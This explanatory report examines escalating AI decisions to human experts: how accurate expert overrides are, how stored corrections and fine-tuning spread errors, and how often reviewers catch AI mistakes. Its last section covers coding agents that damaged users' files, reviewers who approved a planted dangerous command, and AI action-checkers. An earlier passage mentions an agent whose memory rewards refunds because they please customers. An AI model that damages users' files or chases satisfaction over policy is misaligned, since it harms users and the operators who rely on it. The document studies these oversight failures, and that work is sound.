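The AI and the expert disagree on 140 of the 1,000 cases (14%), and the expert is wrong in 95 of those (68%). A company that counts every override as an AI error would put the AI's error rate at 14% instead of 5%. If it trained the AI on the overrides alone, about two-thirds of the labels would be wrong. That is above the 50% limit in the table above, so more data would make the AI worse. Training on all 1,000 labels is much safer, since only 10% of them are wrong.

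How often an expert's override is wrong depends on how the system chose the case. In the first worked example, the AI was right on 52% of the cases it escalated. An expert with 90% accuracy would disagree with it on about 48% of those cases and be wrong in only 11% of the disagreements. The AI was right on over 96% of the answers that the system kept instead of escalating. If the same expert audited a random sample of these, the expert would be wrong in about 75% of the disagreements. Overrides from random audits therefore need a second review much more than overrides of escalated cases do.

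Asking a second expert works well if that expert's mistakes are independent too. Suppose the 140 disagreements go to another expert with 90% accuracy, and the system replaces the AI's answer only if both experts agree. The share of overrides that are wrong falls from 68% to 19%. About 19 of the 1,000 final answers are wrong, compared with 50 for the AI alone and 100 for the first expert alone.

Experts sometimes override an AI's answer without thinking it is wrong. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) lists five reasons why a clinician might reject an AI's recommendation. The clinician may know something about the patient that the system doesn't, read the same evidence differently, lack the time, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry the recommendation out. Only a different reading of the evidence counts directly against the recommendation. In the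 paper's example, 35 of 50 doctors reject a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend, because they are unsure how to start a patient on it. A system that treats every rejection as evidence against the drug will stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues, who work at a healthcare company, say they ran into this problem in a live service. Their solution has to infer the reason for each override, since clinicians don't record it, and they have not yet published a test of it.

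A mistaken expert can also mislead the AI on the current case. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to eight language models in 21 configurations, with and without a clinician's reasoning. With that reasoning, the models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list of possible diagnoses included it, partly because they could copy it, and 5.4 points less often on average when the list left it out. In the latter case, GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way, and kept the benefit of good advice.

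### How often experts agree

Physicians often disagree when they judge AI answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an AI's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5%. If every case had one right answer and all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time, and learning from their labels would take about 1.8 times as many labels as learning from error-free ones.

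Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Giving experts the missing facts may therefore reduce disagreement in a way that picking different experts would not, although the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in physicians' leniency also explained little.

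No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of this disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a lot. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Other recent measurements are similar. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other on 77% of scores for one set of teaching cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that physicians agreed on whether an AI's answer was correct 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who each reject most answers will often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement,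 was between 0.56 and 0.66. The physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were (0.21 on a comparable scale), which casts doubt on any escalation rule that relies on experts to label the hard cases.

### When no single answer is right

Agreement was much weaker in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented user messages on eight qualities, using five-point scales. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute session to align how they used the scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

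For comparison, *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five experts' ratings of diagnoses and prescriptions. The standard conversion gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, which is still well above the psychiatrists.

The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. One of the eight qualities they rated was how clearly a response set out the AI's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this quality, including nearly all of those that the most lenient one gave a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist wanted each response to state outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help. The average of their scores, 3, matches neither view. The three psychiatrists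 also disagreed more over responses about suicide than those about ADHD. With only three raters, the study can't show how common such disagreements are, but it shows that training and shared instructions don't always remove them.

Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement between experts instead of averaging it away. An escalation system still has to send the user one answer, so someone with authority has to choose a standard for correct answers before an expert's accuracy can be defined. Until then, the answer depends on which expert is on duty, and a system that learns from the experts will learn a mixture of their standards that depends on the shift schedule.

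### Correcting a steady bias

A system can correct an expert's predictable bias if it has true answers to compare with the expert's. Suppose a forecaster's temperatures are 3 degrees too high on average, with random errors of about 1 degree on top. The average squared error is 10, but it falls to 1 if the system subtracts the 3 degrees. Suppose also that the AI's own forecast has a squared error of 4 and that asking the forecaster adds a penalty of 1. The total for asking is then 11 with the raw answer and 2 with the corrected one, so asking is better than using the AI's forecast only if the system corrects the answer.

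The first answer arrives before the system has learned any correction, so its loss is about 11, and the system may stop asking too soon, as described earlier. Montreuil and colleagues designed Response-Aware UCB, released in October 2026, to avoid this. For each expert, it fits one correction from that expert's record and another from all the experts' records, then combines them, giving more weight to whichever has worked better. The size of the correction can vary with how far the expert's answer is from the AI's.

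When deciding whether to ask, the method estimates how good the expert would be once the correction is finished. Besides the bonus for uncertain experts, it gives less weight to results from unfamiliar situations, where an unfinished correction could distort the estimate most. Under the paper's assumptions, the total loss during learning grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

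On four streams of forecasts, the method's cost, including fees, was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best rival that used experts' answers without correcting them. When the fee rose fiftyfold on one stream, the share of rounds in which the method asked for an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%. However, the experts were computer models or simulations, and every answer was a number.

The method also assumes that the true outcome becomes available every round, whether or not the system consulted an expert. This is realistic for tomorrow's temperature, but a moderation team may never learn whether a post it removed was harmful. Without outcomes, the system can detect that the forecaster's prediction is 3 degrees above the AI's, but not which prediction is wrong.

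### Experts who change during the day

An expert's accuracy can also shift within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Under the earlier cost rule, the escalation threshold should fall by as many percentage points as the expert's accuracy, so a system with a fixed threshold sends a tired expert too many cases.

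Mou and colleagues trained systems that adjust to changes in experts' accuracy and tested them on sequences of 50 photographs. The experts were simulated, but their accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators.

| Annotator | Ignores time | Tracks the expert | Tracks the expert, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
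| Mild decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest gain was too uncertain to confirm. Mou and colleagues picked these three annotators because their accuracy changed, so they are favourable cases. Accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 of the 2,571 annotators.

As the last column shows, withholding feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The feedback added little because the system had already learned when each annotator tended to make mistakes. A simpler version with a separate rule for each position in the sequence did about as well. If staff tire at predictable times, a manager could probably get most of the benefit by considering only the time.

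Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy changed unexpectedly, adding as much as 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop. But the system gets feedback only on cases it sends to the expert. If it stops using a tired expert, it won't detect the recovery unless it occasionally sends a case to check.

### Second opinions and shared mistakes

If three experts each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting requires three reviews per question, though, and it counts a poor expert's vote as much as a good one's.

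Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each expert's reliability without an answer key. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the method as repeating two steps until the estimates stabilize. The first step uses the current estimates of the experts' error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and the second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The process can start from a majority vote.

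This works because how often experts agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose three experts are right 95%, 90% and 70% of the time, and equally often on "yes" and "no" cases. The first two will agree on 86% of cases, the first and third on 68%, and the second and third on 66%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces those three rates, so the system can calculate the accuracies from the rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the system must also know from another source that at least one particular expert is better than chance, since three experts who were wrong 95%, 90% and 70% of the time would produce the same agreement rates.

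The method also assumes that each case has one true answer, which *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) questions. If the method were applied to the psychiatrists, it would treat a difference in their standards as someone's error.

Shared mistakes do the most damage. Suppose two experts trained from the same outdated manual. Each is right 80% of the time, and they always make the same mistakes. A third expert is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The first two agree on every case, and each agrees with the third on 74%. Working backwards from these agreement rates as before, the system estimates that the first two are always right and that the third, who is actually the most accurate, is right 74% of the time. If one of the first two gives a second opinion on the other's answer, it won't catch these mistakes either, because both experts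 make them.

Knowing everyone's true accuracy doesn't solve this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which tend to make the same errors. A method that uses each judge's true accuracy but assumes the judges err independently still picks the wrong answer. Real models share errors too. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the measured rate at which two models agree on a false claim can exceed the maximum estimated by the Dawid–Skene method.

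More reviews can make matters worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a system that repeatedly asks reviewers whether an existing label is right. If the reviewers share a bias towards the label that is stronger than their ability to spot the error, and the system treats their verdicts as independent, its confidence in the wrong label rises to certainty.

A system that allows for reviewer bias avoids false certainty, but it can stay fairly confident in a wrong label no matter how many reviews it gets. Suppose biased reviewers approve a wrong label exactly as often as unbiased reviewers approve a right one. If the system initially gives the label a 70% chance of being right and the bias a 30% chance of being present, its confidence in a wrong label that the bias supports settles at 84%.

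Asking experts for a new label, instead of a verdict on the old one, can resolve the deadlock if their bias affects labeling and reviewing differently. Seeing the same AI draft can also lead experts to the same mistake, which is one reason to get some second opinions from people who haven't seen it. But if every available expert learned from the outdated manual, they will repeat its errors in their new labels, and the system needs evidence from outside the group, such as a later test result.

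## How do expert answers change what the system does next time?

An expert's answer settles one case, but it affects later cases only if the system keeps it. The system can store the answer and look it up when a similar case arrives, turn it into a written rule, or fine-tune the model on it, which means adjusting the model's weights so that it tends to produce similar answers.

### Storing the answer

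CataractBot is a WhatsApp service that answers questions from cataract patients and their families at an eye hospital in Bangalore. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...* (Sachdeva, Ramjee et al., 2024) covers 24 weeks of its use, during which 318 people sent it 1,992 messages, and five doctors and two patient coordinators checked its answers.

A senior surgeon reviews the doctors' corrections before they enter the bot's knowledge base. *CataractBot* (2024), the paper that introduced the service, explains that the surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and answers every evening, decides which to keep, and edits them where necessary. Overnight, the system adds the approved pairs to a document that takes priority over its other sources. During the 24 weeks, the surgeon approved 205 of 290 pairs. Some of the edits replaced a particular date or staff name with wording that would suit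 any patient.

The share of answers that experts marked "accurate and complete" rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise could come from easier questions or less strict experts.

One answer is enough to create an entry, but the entry helps only with questions close to the original. Many of the hospital's questions, such as which lens a patient would get, had no reusable answer. Splitting an answer into parts can make it useful for more questions. The database assistant in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (2025) stores whole questions, smaller subtasks and single facts about the database as separate memories, so a fact learned from one question can help with a quite different one.

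Stored answers can also contradict each other. One doctor approved the bot's advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, another changed it to two weeks, and the surgeon added the second answer without removing the first. The bot then gave some patients "10 days", others "2 weeks" and others "10-14 days", and each doctor kept correcting it. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a separate section of the knowledge base for each doctor's preferences.

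Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the stored corrections reduced the experts' workload, but only in the sense that the experts had fewer corrections to write, each of which took about a minute and a half on average. The bot still sent its medical and logistical answers for review throughout the study, even as they improved.

### Turning answers into rules

*Learning on the Job* tests agents that write a rule after each case. The agents handle 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and can search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, one version receives only word of whether it succeeded, while another also receives the correct sequence of actions if it failed. The "expert" is the benchmark's stored answer key, so the feedback is never late or wrong.

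Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. These averages include the first attempts, when the agents had no feedback on the task. By the fourth attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 was solving 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26.

An agent can still fail a task when the correct answer is in its memory. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the tasks every time. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once but never solved the other 62, even though it received the right actions after each failure. The agent still has to search for the rule, recognise that it applies and carry out every step.

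The rules also helped little on tasks the agents hadn't yet seen. The agents attempted every task once before attempting any task a second time, so during the later first attempts their memory already held lessons from other tasks. Those attempts went about as well as attempts with no memory. This is partly because most tasks in the benchmark depend on a rule specific to that task.

Rules generalised further in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The system answers questions about 159 cancer trial records, including questions about details that the table only implies, such as a drug's class. It groups corrections by type of question and writes a short program to reproduce them. If it has at least six distinct corrected values, it holds back 30% of them as a test and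 keeps the program only if the program reproduces at least 90% of the held-back values and at least 90% of the rest.

The corrections came from reference answers rather than clinicians. The system used 299 of these answers, about ten per question type, to write 24 programs. On 1,201 new questions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Accuracy also rose from 84.1% to 90.5% on trials not used for the corrections, so the programs did more than reproduce the reference answers. The gains varied widely by question type. Scores on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21% to 93%, while 20 of the 31 types hardly changed.

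The system's score on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels, fell from 100% to 5.9% when it applied a program it had learned for a neighbouring question type. A test on held-back corrections can't prevent this, because those corrections come from the cases the rule was written for. Roy Choudhury and colleagues now regard expert approval of each learned rule as a required step.

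A rule that many runs support can still be wrong, so frequent confirmation is not a safe substitute for that approval. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes an IBM system that learns rules from its own runs, with no human teacher. From many runs, it had learned the rule that an agent should stop reading a paged list at the first page with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the pages held five items each, so it always stopped after the first page. The researchers had to rewrite the rule by hand.

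If a company discovers that an expert misread a policy, it has to find every rule based on her answer before it can remove them. To do that, it needs a record of where each rule came from. An early version of IBM's software merged similar lessons and silently dropped details of where they came from.

*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts lessons into four stores: facts about the field, constraints learned from failures, reusable methods, and an order from easy cases to hard ones. The lessons again come from the agent's own logs. Agents with these stores got full marks on all six types of task, while the best rival method's scores ranged from 3.8 out of 4 for analysing a model's training to 1.3 for managing a team of AI researchers. A second agent that inherited the lessons was tested on the same six types of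 task they came from, so the results are good evidence for reuse on recurring work but very little evidence about new work. Ma and colleagues themselves expect transfer to be limited when tasks are only partly alike.

### One refund, stored and reused

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days. A customer asks for $180 back on a pair of headphones 45 days after ordering them, and the system escalates the request because it is late. The expert can see on her screen that the courier delivered the parcel three weeks late. She replies "Yes, refund", and the system stores the request with her reply.

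A month later, another customer asks for a refund on the same headphones, 44 days after ordering. This parcel arrived on time. The two requests are worded almost identically, so the search returns the first ruling. That precedent raises the system's confidence, and it issues the refund without escalating to an expert.

The expert was right, but the system didn't save the fact she relied on. Suppose 38 customers a month make late requests for parcels that arrived on time. If reviewers audit a random 1% of the answers, the shop will have paid 100 wrong refunds on average by the time the first one turns up in an audit. That takes more than two and a half months and costs $18,000.

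A customer-satisfaction score would make this worse, since people who get refunds are usually pleased. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tests a customer-service agent with a memory in which customers are satisfied 99.5% of the time when given a refund and 2% of the time when the agent explains the policy.

In *Learning on the Job*, when two look-alike cases have different correct actions, the agent writes one rule with a branch for each. Every condition must be something a later agent can observe. For the shop, the rule would be: "WHEN a refund request comes more than 30 days after the order, IF the parcel arrived late THEN count the 30 days from delivery, IF it arrived on time THEN refuse." The rule would prompt the agent to look up the delivery date.

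The system can write the second branch only after an expert has ruled on the second kind of case, but the stored precedent keeps that case from being escalated. An easy precaution is to send the first few reuses of any new ruling back to an expert.

### Questioning the expert

The shop's system could also have asked the expert, while she still had the case open, whether she would pay if the parcel had arrived on time. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) trained a model to question an expert until it has a plan that an agent can carry out. The experts were ten people who play the video game Minecraft.

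The agent first tries to fix its own mistakes and asks for help only after more than three failures in a row. The questioning model then talks to the player, fills in what the player left out and writes a plan. This model was trained on general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer, with no Minecraft data.

On hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone, 68% with the player's advice as given, and 82% when the model questioned the player first. Questioning also cut the player's time per task from 310 seconds to 79, probably largely because players no longer had to read the agent's log to work out what was wrong.

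The agent doesn't keep any of this advice after the task. The plan goes into its instructions for the current attempt only, and Wang and colleagues deliberately removed its memory of earlier solutions. Their experiment shows how to get a more complete answer from an expert, which would be worth storing, but they didn't test whether storing it helps.

### Fine-tuning on the answer

Fine-tuning needs far more examples. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes metacognitive policy optimisation, which trains a model in two loops. Three copies of the model work on a problem for three rounds. In each round, a copy can endorse another's solution, write a new one or escalate to an expert. The first loop rewards correct answers, with a small penalty for writing a new solution and a larger one for escalating. The second loop fine-tunes the model on the expert's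 worked solutions to the problems it escalated.

The expert was another AI model, GPT-4o-mini in the tests below, despite the paper's title. Training used about 8,000 groups of alternative actions for the first loop and about 2,000 expert solutions for the second. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each cell shows the share of problems solved, then the share of decisions that were escalations.

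| Training | School maths | Competition maths | Multiple-choice knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2%, 29% | 33.3%, 24% | 68.3%, 19% |
| First loop only | 88.4%, 26% | 32.5%, 20% | 70.5%, 15% |
| Both loops | 89.9%, 17% | 35.8%, 12% | 73.6%, 5% |

The first loop reduced escalation slightly, and most of the remaining drop came with the expert's solutions. Accuracy rose at the same time, so the model wasn't simply keeping problems it should have escalated. However, the escalation figures count individual decisions, and each problem involves up to nine, so the share of problems that reached the expert could be much higher.

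The model also improved when it worked without an expert, from 72.8% to 82.1% on school maths and from 58.0% to 61.6% on the knowledge questions. Training had changed the model itself, so it didn't have to retrieve anything. But the training problems closely resembled the test problems, so the results don't show how much the model would improve on less similar problems.

A wrong answer stored in a memory has its full effect every time the system retrieves it, whereas one bad solution among 2,000 fine-tuning examples has little effect. But if the experts' answers are consistently biased, fine-tuning can spread that bias to questions that no expert ever answered. The operator can't delete the bias from the weights afterwards, and has to go back to an earlier copy of the model, train it again without the bad examples and repeat the safety tests.

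Bad examples are much easier to catch before training. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a customer-support design, staff choose between two AI drafts and note any missing information while they serve customers. A human expert and a language model check these notes for conflicts before they are added to the training data.

### Does escalation shrink as the system learns?

The experts' workload should shrink for recurring questions, but there is less direct evidence for this than the claim's popularity suggests. Yang and colleagues measured a fall in escalations, but the expert in their study was an AI. In the hospital, human experts made corrections less often but continued their reviews.

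Suppose experts receive 1,000 cases a month. 700 cases repeat one of 50 common questions and take two minutes each, and the other 300 are one-offs that take eight minutes each. If the system learns all 50 answers perfectly, the number of cases falls by 70%, but the experts' time falls by only 37%, from 3,800 minutes to 2,400, because the slow cases remain.

The experts will also be wrong more often. If they are right on 95% of the common questions and 80% of the one-offs, their average accuracy drops from 90.5% to 80% when only the one-offs still reach them, even though their skill hasn't changed. A company that set its escalation threshold using the old average would now send experts some cases that the AI is more likely to get right.

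Rare cases can be useful for learning. In the IBM experiments, 144 of one model's 191 rules came from a single run each. Using all 191 rules raised the share of tasks solved from 79.8% to 89.3%, while a twelve-rule summary raised it only to 82.7%. A weaker model did best with about 29 rules selected for each task and seemed to have trouble using the full set of 199.

A rare case doesn't provide enough examples to test the rule. Roy Choudhury and colleagues require six distinct values before they hold any back for testing. If a question comes up twice a year, collecting six would take three years, and the policy may have changed by then. Until somebody has checked the rule on other cases, the system has the same problem as in the refund example, with one correct ruling and no way to tell which of its facts mattered.

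## Do people catch an AI's errors when asked to check them?

A reviewer can let an AI's error through by examining the case and still accepting the wrong answer, or by approving the answer without examining the case. Better information may help with the first failure, but it can't help a reviewer who doesn't read it.

### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied the first failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the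 next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed it on 42% of the sounds. They had an extra warning in that block, because the picture of the heart sound on the screen came from a different recording than the audio. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 37.5% said so.

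Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through so that the AI's answer doesn't become their starting point. It did not help, as this group scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

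The accuracy of this group's first answers hardly changed across the four blocks, so participants had not become worse at hearing the difference. They gave up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also began to fall sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

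The paper proposes two standards for successful oversight, which are that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard in the opening block, where they scored 81% but would have scored 90% by accepting every AI answer. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people working without it, so they missed the second standard.

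Which standard an operator needs depends on what would happen without the check. If the AI's draft would go straight to the user, the expert has to improve on the draft. If an expert will decide the case anyway, the operator can choose whether to show her the draft. In the first worked example, the AI was right on 52% of the cases it escalated, about as often as in the third block of heart sounds, where people did worse with the AI than without it. That is a reason to consider hiding the draft on escalated cases. But an expert who knows that the AI was unsure may be more sceptical than someone who has just read that it is 96% accurate, and nobody tested that here.

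The experiment was a severe test because few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and participants had no patient to examine and no medical history. However, they worked in a quiet room with nothing else to do, and a subtler malfunction in a busy clinic would probably be harder to notice. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so some of the decline could have another cause.

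### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls it an error of commission when someone acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, covers an experiment on each.

In the first study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made errors much more common than they would be in a deployed system, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

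In the second experiment, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Ten readers is a small group, but the result suggests that an expert who audits an answer the system did not escalate may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is safe.

Clinicians perform worse with wrong AI advice in nearly every study that tests it, according to the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

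Mitchell and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain alert to automation bias. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done worse without the course.

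### When a person and an AI beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an expert confirms or overrides a draft. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

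The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. The table shows two tasks from one study in the meta-analysis, which used the same interface for both. It also shows a later trial from Sánchez's review, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Scores for the written cases are medians.

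| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes on the bird images were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time. People reached 90% with the AI's help, so they must usually have known which answer to trust. The same calculation gives 88% for the hotel reviews, but people reached only 69% and would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule an AI.

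AI systems have become much better since these experiments, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. Escalation can partly avoid the problem because it selects cases where the AI is weak, and the expert may still be better at those.

The experiments may also understate how well people can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included feedback conditions. When the AI explained its answers and people also got feedback, people and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31.

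None of those studies varied only the feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. The range of uncertainty around the 0.30 estimate also includes zero. Feedback doesn't always work, either. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw the AI's classification and the outcome for each patient but struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI.

Still, feedback would be easy to try in an escalation system, where experts often get none. The HR partner who taps "yes, same" may never find out whether the answer was right.

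The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with the standard two readers, and reading took 44% less work. This shows that AI support improved on existing practice, which is the second of the two standards. The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because it did not test the AI alone or count how many of its errors they caught.

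Sánchez hypothesizes that screening and written diagnosis differ because a written diagnosis takes more effort to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* gives this some support, as it found that explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easier than solving the task from scratch.

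### Getting people to look harder

Earlier studies found that cognitive forcing makes people rely less on an AI. But people who rely less on an AI also reject more of its correct answers. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. Showing its answer only on request, a form of cognitive forcing, did not improve overall accuracy. People asked for the answer on 27% of pairs and followed it more readily when they had asked. They made more mistakes on pairs where they had not seen a correct answer.

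There was little room for improvement, because the AI was right on 148 of the 160 pairs each person saw and wrong on only 12. If a new design led people to catch three more of the 12 errors, a large gain, just three extra mistakes on the other 148 pairs would cancel it.

Programmers also miss errors when they check an AI's code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a series of tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants had read that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28% of the silent defects in the first round. They fixed 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. The improvement may have come from this feedback, from practice, or from both.

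Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had caught a defect. They rated it at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they handed over defective code. Time was a better indicator, since they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. When they dealt with the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, so software that measured effort by keystrokes would count careful reading as idleness.

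A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, a single good answer from the AI can be enough to make people less careful, and most AI systems give long runs of good answers.

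### When people stop looking

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code normally asked permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

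Users behaved quite differently when the agent showed them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Some probably changed their minds rather than spotting an error by the agent, but they must have read the plans to object to them. Plans are also easier to judge than raw commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common type of approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer the least information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

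That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI checker reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

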